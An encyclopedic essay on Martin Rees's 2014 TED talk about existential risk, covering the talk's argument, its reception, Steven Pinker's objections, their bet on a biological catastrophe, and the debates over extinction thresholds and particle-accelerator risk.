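# Martin Rees's 2014 TED talk "Can we prevent the end of the world?"

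## What Rees said in the talk and how it was received

*Can we prevent the end of the world?* is a talk by the British cosmologist Martin Rees about disasters that could wipe out humanity. He gave it in Vancouver in March 2014 at the annual conference of TED, an American organisation that films talks for a general audience and releases them online. In just under seven minutes, Rees argued that this is the first century in which one species, ours, can determine the planet's future, and that the worst dangers now come from people rather than nature. He also argued that extinction would be so much worse than any other catastrophe that humanity should not accept even a one-in-a-billion risk of it.

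This subject is usually called existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. TED's summary of a later talk, Sandberg's *Humanity on the Edge of Extinction* (2017), gives a similar definition that covers threats to humanity's "survival or long-term flourishing". Both definitions include cases where people survive but never recover. Rees used the term in Vancouver, but his argument there was almost entirely about extinction.

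### The speaker and the occasion

Rees made his name with research on galaxy formation, black holes and gamma-ray bursts. He then became Director of Cambridge's Institute of Astronomy, Master of Trinity College, a member of the House of Lords from 2005, and President of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010 (biographical note to his lecture *The world in 2050*). He became Astronomer Royal, an honorary post, in 1995 and held it for 30 years (Royal Astronomical Society, *Michele Dougherty becomes first female Astronomer Royal*). The British government named Dougherty, a space physicist, as his successor in a press release of 30 July 2025, *Astronomer Royal*.

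Rees has worked publicly on catastrophe since at least 2003, when he published *Our Final Century*, a survey of the main threats facing humanity. In the interview *Our Fragile Future*, he told Vision that he had for years been giving talks to students and others on scientific responsibility, arms control and the environment. In a Times Higher Education article from around the time the book was published, he already warned that disaffected loners would still exist in mid-century, and that "just one such loner could be one too many" in a connected world open to new biological and computer threats.

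By 2014 Rees had also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. That January, the World Economic Forum's interviewer, introducing Rees in *The overlooked risks that threaten our world* (2014), called the centre "recently set up". On 26 February the founders gave a public lecture in Cambridge, *Existential Risk* (2014). When they announced it, they said that our own technology may pose the greatest threats to human survival in the coming century, and that its benefits will be enormous if we get through safely. Rees gave his TED talk in Vancouver a few weeks later.

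TED invited "All-Star" speakers from earlier years to its week-long thirtieth-anniversary conference, as Eich reported in *MIT All-Stars Shine at TED's 30th* (2014). Rees qualified because he had spoken at TEDGlobal, a sister conference, in 2005. An astronomy blogger who attended as a TED Fellow wrote in *Ideas Worth Spreading* (2014) that the All-Star sessions took place in a second venue, slightly smaller than the main amphitheatre and "totally packed-out". The All-Stars, who included Tim Berners-Lee, Jimmy Wales and General Stanley McChrystal, had four minutes each, compared with the usual 12 or 18 for speakers on the main stage.

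Rees ran over his allotted time. TED lists his TED2014 talk as 6 minutes 52 seconds long and released in August 2014; Berners-Lee's talk took 6 minutes 43 seconds. The online catalogue TheTVDB, in its 2015 entry for Rees's talk, dates the YouTube release to 25 August. Even nearly seven minutes left little room for argument, and Rees stated most of the steps in his reasoning without defending them.

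### The argument in order

Rees began with a joke about his book's title. He had called it *Our Final Century?*, but his British publishers cut the question mark, and the American ones changed the title to *Our Final Hour* because, he said, Americans like instant gratification "and the reverse".

Rees then turned to the book's theme. He said that the Earth has existed for 45 million centuries, and that this one is special because a single species can now determine the whole planet's future. For nearly all of that time the threats were natural (disease, earthquakes and asteroids), but he said the worst will come from us from now on. In a lecture that November, whose text appeared in the New Statesman, he added a premise he had left out of the talk, that the yearly risk from asteroids is no bigger for us than it was for the Neanderthals, while the hazards that humans create "now loom far larger".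 His examples in Vancouver included nuclear weapons, network breakdowns that can cascade around the world, air travel that can spread a pandemic within days, and social media that can spread panic and rumour at the speed of light.

Rees then said that people worry too much about air crashes, carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation, while they and their politicians are in denial about catastrophes. He said that these catastrophes probably won't happen, but argued that a devastating event justifies a substantial premium even when it is unlikely, just as householders buy fire insurance.

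Rees then said that within a few decades, millions of people will be able to misuse biotechnology as they now misuse computer technology. In support, he cited the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had predicted in a TED talk that children would design new organisms as routinely as Dyson's own generation played with chemistry sets.

Dyson had meant this as good news. His talk *Let's look for life in the outer solar system* (2003) was mainly about where to search for life beyond Earth, but it also touched on biotechnology at home. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Freeman Dyson on Do-It-Yourself Biotech and Extraterrestrial Life* (2008), he said that computers succeeded once they became toys that children could take home, and "that has to happen with biotech". He set out the idea more fully in a short essay, *Biotechnology will be thoroughly domesticated in the next fifty years*. He imagined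 kits for gardeners to design their own roses and for animal breeders to design their own lizards and snakes, and games played with real eggs and seeds by children as young as kindergarten age. Rees drew a warning from this forecast. He allowed that it may lie on the fringe of science fiction, but said that if even part of it came true, our ecology and our species would not survive long unscathed.

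To show why, he asked the audience to think of environmental extremists who believe the planet would be better off with far fewer people, and asked what would happen when they mastered synthetic biology (the design and construction of living things). He expected its techniques to be widespread by 2050. He added in one sentence that nightmares about robots and computer networks might also be real by then.

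Rees said that we must try to prevent all this through regulation, but he doubted that it would work, because research and industry are too competitive, too global and too driven by commercial pressure. He compared the effort with the drug laws. He also warned that the global village will have its village idiots, "and they'll have a global range".

Roughly halfway through, Rees gave a 50 per cent chance of a "severe setback" to society this century, by which he meant grave damage that humanity survives. CSER, however, later presented the figure from his book in a podcast summary as humanity's odds of lasting past 2100. He then turned to events that might end all life. Some people had feared that a new particle accelerator would destroy the Earth or tear the fabric of space. Rees and others could reassure them because cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, had already produced the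 same collisions countless times. He said scientists should be cautious when there is no such precedent in nature, and biologists should avoid releasing genetically modified pathogens that could be devastating.

The philosophical part of the talk starts four and a half minutes in and lasts little more than a minute. Rees compared a scenario in which 90 per cent of humanity dies with one in which everyone does. He called the second "incomparably worse", though some would call it 10 per cent worse, going by the body count. He argued as an astronomer that the sun has about five billion years left before it flares up, and that the universe may go on forever. Evolution beyond the human stage, on Earth and far from it, could therefore last as long as the evolution that produced us, and it would be faster because technology would drive it instead of natural selection. With so much at stake, he concluded,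 we should not accept even a one-in-a-billion risk that extinction would prevent this future.

In the last minute of the talk, Rees said that the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable, and that for this reason he and his colleagues were setting up a centre at Cambridge to study how to reduce existential risks. He suggested only that it was worthwhile for "a few people" to think about such disasters, with help from others. He ended with the biologist Peter Medawar's comparison of the bells that toll for mankind to the bells on Alpine cattle. Medawar had said that the bells hang from our own necks, and that it must be our fault if they do not make a tuneful sound.

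### What was new since 2005

Much of this repeated his earlier talk, *Is this our final century?* (Rees, 2005). That talk ran for more than seventeen minutes, and he spent the first eight on cosmology, with slides of dying stars, colliding scales of physics and a possible multitude of Big Bangs. When he turned to the human future, he told the same joke about the American title. He also presented this century as special, using a calendar in which one year stood for the Earth's whole lifetime and the twenty-first century lasted a quarter of a second in June. He warned of a "weirdo" with the mindset of someone who designs computer viruses, and said that a technical accident could do as much harm, "error rather than terror". He called even a tiny probability of catastrophe unacceptable when the damage could be global.

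The 2014 talk is sharper than the 2005 one, which did not include the fire insurance, the accelerator, the comparison of 90 with 100 per cent, or any figure for the century's dangers. In 2005 Rees had refused, in general terms, to accept tiny risks of any global catastrophe. He now refused even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, because of the value of the future that extinction would destroy. He had described the same long future at greater length in 2005, including the creatures who will watch the sun die and who will differ from us as much as we do from bacteria. But he used it then mostly to convey how much is still to come, and had not yet made it the premise of an argument about which risks to take.

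His remedy changed as well. In 2005 he discussed the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had written an alarmed article about robots taking over and had proposed that science give up its dangerous branches. Rees did not share the alarm about robots, and he called the proposal "absurdly naive". Every discovery has good and bad uses, he said, and the discoverer usually cannot foresee them, so people who want the benefits of science have to accept the risks. He put his hope in the conscience of scientists, and wanted biologists, computer experts and environmentalists to follow the example of the elderly Einstein and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who founded the Pugwash movement for arms control. In 2014 he mentioned neither man. He proposed a research centre instead, and was gloomier about what rules can do. He also no longer said that we must accept the hazards of science, a claim that would have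 fit poorly with the one-in-a-billion line.

### Audience and reception

The talk drew a large audience, though a smaller one than Rees's 2005 TED talk. A website that republishes TED's data for language learners, last updated on 12 January 2020, lists 1,283,785 views for the 2014 talk and 2,914,928 for the 2005 one. The older video had been online for years longer. CSER's page for it, *Earth in its final century?* (2008), is dated 15 April 2008. If the video went online at about that time, and if the counts date from the site's last update, the two talks drew views at nearly the same rate, roughly 250,000 a year for the older and 240,000 for the newer. MPR News also quoted the older talk in July 2012, in *Martin Rees on "From Here to Infinity"*, to introduce his latest book to American radio listeners.

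Press notices of the 2014 talk were short and friendly. The environmental news site Blue and Green Tomorrow, in *TED Talks*, made it the featured talk of the week and summarized its opening points. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted it, in *Can we prevent the end of the world?*, with one line of praise, "Very well thought out, quite intelligent points." The University of Virginia's library catalogue lists it, as *Can we prevent the end of the world?* (2014), in a collection on the "Anthropocene and the Environmental Future". Both the foundation and the library reprinted TED's blurb, in which Rees, as "a concerned member of the human race", asks what is the worst thing that could possibly happen. Rees does not ask this in the talk, and the "concerned member" phrase comes from TED's blurb for his 2005 talk.

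Translators have put the talk into at least Japanese, Chinese, Croatian and Catalan. The Japanese title, roughly "Can we avoid the end of humankind this century?", restores the reference to the century that the English title lacks. The Japanese site prints the translation with the English transcript and has a tool for picking out subjects, verbs and relative words, so some of the audience probably came to learn English.

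In February 2016 the American public broadcaster NPR included Rees in "To Endure", an episode of its TED Radio Hour about resilience. His part, *How Can We Ensure Our Survival As A Species?*, ran for 7 minutes 45 seconds. Radio New Zealand broadcast the episode again on 3 September 2017. According to RNZ's listing, *To Endure* (2017), the other speakers were the polar explorer Ben Saunders, the humanitarian Zainab Salbi and Monica Lewinsky. It is uncertain which of Rees's two TED talks NPR drew on. Its notice refers only to "Lord Martin Rees' TED Talk" and to the many "existential threats we face". Rees used the word "existential" in 2014 but not in 2005. This is only weak evidence for the later talk, because the wording of the notice is NPR's.

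None of these notices or published summaries of the broadcasts disagrees with Rees. Serious criticism of the same claims responds to his books, where he had space to give the arguments he had to leave out in Vancouver.

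## Is this century uniquely dangerous? Rees's fifty per cent and Steven Pinker's objection

Rees argues that technology lets ever smaller groups do enormous harm, and that the harm then spreads through a connected world. In the twentieth century only the leaders of the nuclear powers could have wrecked a civilisation. Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, imagined a world in which ordinary citizens had the same power, and one irrational act or mistake could kill everyone. He thought such a world was perhaps too unstable ever to come about. But he wrote that long before that point, millions of people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day, and that a society that knew it could not prevent such attacks might decay and regress.

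The environmental extremists in the TED talk are a harder problem than ordinary terrorists because they have no reason to hold back. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, a New Statesman essay written with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, Rees (2021) explained that governments, and terrorists with specific aims, will always hesitate to release a pathogen because nobody can predict where it will spread. But a loner who thinks there are too many humans would not care who caught it.

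The two men also said that the technical barriers are falling. Building a nuclear weapon takes elaborate, conspicuous equipment, while biotechnology works on a small scale with tools that have legitimate uses. The first draft of the human genome came from a $3 billion project, and twenty years later sequencing a genome cost less than $1,000. In 2011 Dutch and American research groups showed that it was surprisingly easy to make the H5N1 influenza virus more virulent and more transmissible. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had synthesised the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that someone could also make smallpox. A leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey caused a serious outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007. Because these examples all come from professional laboratories, they are good evidence that experts can make or release dangerous pathogens, but much weaker evidence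 that a lone extremist soon will.

Rees's other premise is that the world is now interconnected. In Vision's *X-Risks and Human Destiny* (2017), he said that a disaster in earlier centuries could devastate one region and leave the rest of the world untouched, but that this is now unlikely.

### What the fifty per cent measures

In his 2003 book, Rees put the odds at "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation on earth" would survive to the end of the century. Tickell (2003) quoted the sentence in his review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. The 50 per cent in Rees's talk was for a severe setback. Neither figure is a probability of extinction, and they describe slightly different events, since a civilisation can survive a severe setback.

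The book's publishers helped to start the confusion. Tickell gave its subtitle as *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival* and thought the publishers wanted to frighten readers. An Australian bookseller's page, QBD's *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, has a blurb that gives "our species" only an even chance of surviving. Journalists repeated this version for years. It appears in Gizmodo's *The Astronomer Royal tells io9 how he plans to save humanity*, in the headline of Salon's *British astrophysicist warns humanity has 50 percent chance of surviving* and, during the pandemic, in The National's *Coronavirus recipe for instability says futurist who predicted extinction event*, which turned it into a 50 per cent chance of "humanity's demise". Readers who look the book up in an online encyclopedia may also find that Rees put the probability of extinction before 2100 at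 around 50 per cent. Illing (2018) was more accurate in *Vox interviews Martin Rees*, writing that the book gave "civilization" an even chance.

In the Open University's *Surviving the 21st Century*, recorded while Rees was President of the Royal Society, the interviewer introduced him with the misreported figure and later asked whether humanity would last to the end of the millennium. Rees said he did not know, but thought it "very unlikely" that humanity would be wiped out. He expected people to get through the next hundred years, perhaps with setbacks.

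Rees has never presented the 50 per cent as the result of a calculation. When Vision asked about its basis in 2017, he replied that "we can't really calculate it", but put the risk of a very severe setback at 50 per cent or more. He expected such a setback to come from the collective pressure of nine or ten billion people or, more probably, from small groups misusing technology "by error or by design". When his book came out, Turney (2003), in the review *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called the figure "pretty much guesswork" but was not reassured, because many of the dangers combined a very small chance with a terrible outcome. Tickell, another reviewer, thought the odds too gloomy and had more faith in human ingenuity, at least once people recognise a problem.

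The estimate is also hard to score because Rees has described the setback in different ways. In Futures Podcast's *Ensuring Humanity's Survival w/ Lord Martin Rees*, he spoke of an end to the steady progress people have got used to. In CSER's *Sunday Times interview Martin Rees*, he explained "catastrophic setbacks" as "social disruptions and so on". Both are much milder than the loss of present civilisation. Mild disasters are more likely than terrible ones, so 50 per cent can hardly be the right figure for all three.

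Even with a precise definition, the outcome of this century could not prove Rees right or wrong on its own. It could only favour his forecast or a rival's. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), and lower scores are better. Rees's forecast of 0.5 would score 0.25 whatever happened. A sceptic who said 0.1 would score 0.01 after a century without a severe setback and 0.81 after a century with one.

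Rees did make one related forecast specific enough to check. In 2018 he told Vox, in remarks that Salon reprinted, that a pandemic that overwhelmed hospitals would cause catastrophic social disruption "long before the number of cases reached 1 percent", because panic would spread instantly. COVID-19 infected far more than 1 per cent of people in most countries and overwhelmed hospitals in several. Governments closed schools, borders and businesses, which was disruptive, but the uncontainable panic he had described did not follow. The pandemic confirmed his point that disease can now travel fast, but suggests that he underestimated how well societies hold together.

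### Pinker's objection

Pinker accepts that terrible things can happen, but thinks Rees greatly overestimates how many people are both willing and able to do them. In *Enlightenment now*, a book on progress in health, wealth and safety, Pinker (2018) breaks the danger into successive fractions: only some people want to commit mass murder, only some of those have the skill to make an effective biological or cyber weapon, only some of their plots succeed, and very few successful plots would end a civilisation rather than cause a disaster "after which life goes on".

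To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that one person in 100,000 wants mass murder, which is 80,000 people in a world of eight billion. If one in 1,000 of them has the skill, 80 remain. If one plot in 100 succeeds, and one success in 100 ends a civilisation, the expected number of such catastrophes is 0.008. If biotechnology becomes so easy that one in ten has the skill, the expected number rises a hundredfold, to 0.8. Pinker's method is sound, but his reassuring answer depends on skill staying rare, and Rees's main claim is that skill will not stay rare.

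On the Long Bets website, where he and Rees made their wager, Pinker also argued from base rates, or how often a kind of event has happened before. He wrote that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened probably will not happen. Few biological attacks were on record. A cult in Oregon had made 751 people ill without killing anyone, and anthrax sent by post had killed five. A Soviet anthrax leak had killed another 66 people. Pinker added that if many people were eager for senseless destruction, every city would see bombings and sabotage daily.

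This record is reassuring about the past, but *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, a response to the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that history is a poor guide to risks without precedent. The objection is fair in fields such as biology, where technology is changing the conditions that produced the record. But it does not provide a probability, and Rees's estimate rests only on his judgement.

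Pinker made that last point himself in a newspaper essay adapted from the book. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so in his view a stated probability of a rare catastrophe only reports how confident the speaker feels. He thinks people are too confident that disaster will come, because vivid disasters come easily to mind and commentators who predict them seem serious while calmer ones seem naive. He recalled the fear that the "Y2K bug" would crash the world's computers at the start of 2000, when almost nothing happened. He also argued that past wars and attacks cannot be used to estimate the probability, because data on the most extreme events are too sparse and erratic. This weakens claims that the danger is low as much as claims that it is high.

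Pinker also thinks that alarm does harm. He wrote that fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that fear of Iraqi weapons was used to justify the invasion of 2003. People who think that everyone is doomed may also stop trying to prevent disaster. In a 2013 survey in four countries, most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that they should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. These examples count against Rees's comparison with fire insurance, because precautions against an imagined enemy can start a war, while an insurance premium costs only money.

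Pinker reverses Rees's claim that this century is uniquely dangerous. He calls this era "a uniquely safe one" because our ancestors could do nothing about asteroids or supervolcanoes, whereas we can track asteroids and may learn to cool supervolcanoes. For extinction, his own figures suggest otherwise. He says a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which implies a natural extinction risk of roughly one in 10,000 per century. If technology removed all of that risk but added a human-made risk of one in 1,000, this century would still be about ten times as dangerous as an average earlier one.

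Pinker has a better case about setbacks. He points out that most civilisations have fallen, and that better farming, medicine or weapons could have saved many of them. Tickell similarly observes in his review that some thirty urban societies have arisen since the last ice age and only ours remains. A high chance of collapse would therefore not be new, but if Rees is right about interconnection, a collapse could now affect the whole world. Later centuries could be even more dangerous, unless the risk of extinction falls to a very low level once humanity gets through this period, as the "time of perils" hypothesis holds.

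Rees replied in the 2021 essay that the declines in violence, poverty and disease were real but could lull people into undue confidence. He argued that, as in finance, one sudden loss can wipe out years of gradual gains, and that rare extreme events make up most of the risk from pandemics and biotechnology. Pinker agreed that wars and pandemics follow this pattern, but maintained that a single evil genius rarely achieves a technological feat, and that mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to derail complicated plots. Rees answered that one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

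### The bet

By then the two had already bet on part of this disagreement. In 2002 Rees publicly bet $1,000 on a biological catastrophe by 2020, and Turney reported that Rees hoped to lose but expected to win. His prediction, on the Long Bets website, was that one act of bioterror or one accident ("bioerror") would kill or harm a million people in the space of six months, and that those six months would begin by the end of 2020. Pinker bet against it in 2017, for $400. The Long Now Foundation, which runs the site, judges each bet and sends the money to the winner's chosen charity, according to its *12 Long Bets and Predictions about 02020* (2020).

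COVID-19 easily passed the threshold. The science writer Matt Ridley counted at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise. The result therefore depended on whether the virus had passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory. The most obvious candidate for a laboratory escape was the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied related viruses in the city where the outbreak began.

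When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees immediately agreed by email to wait, because they could not dismiss the possibility of a lab leak. In a joint essay that June, they wrote that they had been right to wait. Most experts still thought an animal origin more probable, but the consensus had weakened, and President Biden had asked US intelligence officials for a report within 90 days. Rees and Pinker warned that the bet "may never be settled" because of the scientific uncertainty and the secrecy of the Chinese authorities. They found some comfort in the prospect of never knowing, since proof of a leak could turn people against science and lead to crippling regulation.

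Ridley, who thinks that the virus probably came from the laboratory, reported in the Spectator of 7 December 2024 that Rees and Pinker had agreed in 2022 on terms for settling their bet. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter replying to Ridley, explained that they had adopted the criterion and deadline of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus because their own wording was too vague. A Metaculus question that fits this description, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as "No" on 2 January 2025.

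Pinker won on the terms both men had accepted. Ridley's article and Pinker's letter came out before the deadline, so neither records whether the foundation has formally declared the result and paid the charity.

The result is odd because by then both men leaned towards a laboratory origin. Rees told Ridley that the odds had "tilted" that way, and Pinker put the probability at 0.6. The test they had chosen measured what health agencies would say in public, and Ridley had predicted that most would say nothing. Pinker accepted that winning did not resolve the scientific question. The evidence published since then favours an animal origin. In *COVID's origins*, 23 of the 27 original members of a World Health Organization advisory group report that most peer-reviewed evidence supports this explanation. They reached that conclusion in their June 2025 assessment, though they were still waiting for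 information they had requested.

Some commentators treated the bet as a test of Rees's and Pinker's views of the world. UnHerd wrote in 2021 that a laboratory origin would be a blow to Pinker and a reason to pay more attention to people like Rees. A single bet cannot settle which view is right, partly because of the site's rules. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* explains that both sides must stake the same amount, so the wager does not show how likely each thought the event was. Pinker could have accepted it whether he put the chance at 40 per cent or at one in a million.

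A clear win for Rees would also have been much more informative than his defeat. Suppose a pessimist gave such an event a 20 per cent chance and an optimist gave it 1 per cent. If it does not happen, the odds shift towards the optimist by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.99 divided by 0.80), whereas if it does, they shift towards the pessimist by a factor of 20. Rees's defeat is evidence against the confidence that Turney reported in 2003, but hardly any evidence against the view that such disasters are unlikely and still worth preventing.

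Ridley thought COVID-19 was exactly what Rees had predicted. Proof of a lab leak would have supported Rees's warning about bioerror, but the people responsible would have been trained scientists at a state institute. It would have shown little about the extremist in the TED talk, who relies on techniques that Rees expected to be widespread by 2050, thirty years after the bet ended.

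## Should even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction be refused?

Rees used two different arguments about how much caution catastrophes deserve. In his comparison with fire insurance, he weighed a cost against an expected loss, which is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. Later he said that we "shouldn't accept even a one in a billion risk" of extinction, which sets a fixed limit on risk regardless of costs or benefits.

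The insurance argument is the easier one to defend. If a house worth £300,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down each year, the expected loss is £300, and a sensible owner may still pay £400 for cover because the fire would be ruinous. The comparison is imperfect because insurance pays out after the loss, and nobody could be compensated after extinction. Rees's premium has to pay for prevention, as the price of a smoke alarm does, so its value depends on how much it lowers the risk.

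About eight billion people are alive. A one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction means eight million expected deaths, and a programme that halved the risk would save four million lives in expectation. That would justify a large budget even for a government that cared only about living people. A one-in-a-billion risk means eight expected deaths. Societies accept many useful activities that kill more people than that, so Rees's figure can serve as a general limit only if extinction destroys much more than the lives of the people it kills.

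Rees thought it should be, because of the future lives at stake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published a year before the talk, supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. If each person lives about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion. A one-in-a-billion risk of losing them is an expected loss of ten million lives, about the same as a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction when only people alive today are counted. Bostrom's billion years is a more cautious figure than the one in the talk, where Rees called the Earth a planet with "50 million centuries ahead of it". The sun will probably overheat the planet long before those five billion years are up.

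The sum assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person already exists. Some philosophers deny this and hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. On this view, nobody is wronged by never being born, and the expected loss falls back towards eight lives. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that supporters of this view could still recognise harms in extinction other than the years of life that people lose.

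### Ninety per cent and a hundred per cent

Rees's comparison of a disaster that kills 90 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom he did not name. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. His reason was that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and could last another billion years. If that possible history were a day, he wrote, only a fraction of a second would have passed.

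The argument depends on the survivors recovering. If the remaining 10 per cent never rebuilt, killing 90 per cent would destroy much of the same future as killing everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether the public shares Parfit's judgement, lowering the death toll in his example from 99 per cent to 80 to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which step was worse, from the first to the second or from the second to the third.

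In the largest experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five groups. One group got the plain question. Another read about zebras instead of humans, and a third about a catastrophe that leaves people sterile instead of killing them. The fourth was reminded that humanity could have a long future unless it goes extinct. The last read that this future would be very long and better than today "in every conceivable way". The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and ran the first and last with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk. The table gives the percentage who thought the step to extinction was the worse one.

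| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Long and excellent future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit predicted the public's answer correctly, and Rees holds a minority view. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term, which fits the higher figures for zebras and, in Britain, for sterility. But the reminder persuaded only half of the British group and fewer Americans. Large majorities agreed only when they were told that the future would be wonderful. Rees offers the same prospect when he says that post-human evolution could be "even more wonderful" than the process that produced us. In a separate sample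 of 183 Americans, people on average expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those with higher hopes thought extinction worse. So someone with modest hopes may disagree with Rees without having overlooked anything.

The public does not seem to be in denial about the probability either. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports median estimates for extinction this century of 5 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The median American thought the probability would have to reach 30 per cent before prevention became society's highest priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a threat to a city of one million. This lowered their median threshold for human extinction to 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the others,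 but they gave extinction no higher priority against healthcare, education or homelessness. Better information about the odds may therefore do less than Rees hoped.

### Particle accelerators and Kent's question

Rees had published on the accelerator scare he mentions in the talk. Physicists use "vacuum" for the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space. In *How stable is our vacuum?*, Hut and Rees (1983) considered whether our vacuum is only a local low point, in which case a bubble of a still lower state could form, expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. To assess whether a new accelerator could trigger this, they calculated that some 100,000 cosmic-ray collisions at energies of 10¹¹ GeV or more had already occurred within our past light cone, the region from which a signal could have reached us by now. None had set off such a bubble, and laboratory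 collisions, according to Hut's later account, *Vacuum Stability*, barely exceed 1,000 GeV, a hundred-millionth of that energy.

Later physics supports their conclusion about colliders. Strumia (2023) calculated in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* that even ultra-high-energy collisions are extremely unlikely to trigger vacuum decay. Physicists still don't know whether the vacuum could decay at all. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 20 physicists, who on average gave a 46 per cent chance that it could. Eleven of them thought that no technology, however advanced, could trigger it. Stone and colleagues stressed that their results have no bearing on the safety of existing or planned colliders.

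Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival does not by itself show that such catastrophes are rare, because observers can only find themselves in a place that has not been destroyed. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years, anyone alive to study the record would find that their own region had always escaped. They tried to remove this bias by using the Earth's age. If such catastrophes were frequent, they argued, most civilisations would have arisen on planets that formed early, whereas the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that sterilising catastrophes happen at most once per billion years. Assuming that the dangerous collisions occur in nature at least 1,000 times as often as in accelerators, they put the accelerator risk below one in a trillion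 per year and called that "reassuringly small".

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent rejected both the derivation and the adjective. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, he argued that if planets face a constant danger after they form, early and late planets are equally likely to survive long enough to produce observers, so we can't infer the size of that danger from when the Earth formed. The inference works only for a catastrophe that would also have stopped the planet from forming. Vacuum decay is plausibly such a catastrophe, but asteroids and most of the other dangers on Tegmark and Bostrom's list are not.

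In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) had already asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead, a question he thought nobody had seriously examined. He was responding to the debate over whether a collider at the American laboratory Brookhaven might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. A panel from CERN, the European physics laboratory, used astronomical evidence to put the risk below two in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life. Kent multiplied this by the six billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. The panel's leader called the multiplication "absurd". Another group of physicists had described an upper limit of about one in 10,000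 on the risk as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but dropped the phrase after Kent objected.

These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk may well be zero, as the theoretical arguments suggest. But the CERN bound is 20 times Rees's one in a billion, so the collider would fail his test if that bound were the only evidence.

Rees's figure is far too lenient by Kent's reckoning. British nuclear waste rules allowed at most a one-in-a-million risk per year of killing about five people. Applied to the whole population, that standard requires a risk of extinction below 10⁻¹⁵ per year, a million times stricter than one in a billion, without giving any weight to future generations. When Kent added 10¹⁷ future lives, the limit fell to 10⁻²². The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests only if the chance of a global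 catastrophe exceeded three in a million. Rees does not explain in the talk why the right number is one in a billion, or whether it applies to a year, a century or a single experiment.

It is also doubtful that anyone could show that a new technology meets this standard. Bostrom notes that when an analysis gives a tiny probability, the chance that it contains a hidden flaw may be much larger. Suppose that physicists calculate a risk of one in a trillion, that one such calculation in 1,000 is badly wrong, and that the real risk in those cases is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. This supports Rees's call for special care with experiments that have no precedent in nature, but it makes his one-in-a-billion figure hard to use.

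### Vast stakes and unavoidable risks

Multiplying small probabilities by enormous futures can produce strange conclusions. If future minds run on computers, Bostrom's estimate rises to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He calculates that even if this figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than saving a billion people. By this reasoning, a remote chance of a vast outcome overrides every ordinary good, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Anyone who can describe a large enough stake can then demand almost any sacrifice.

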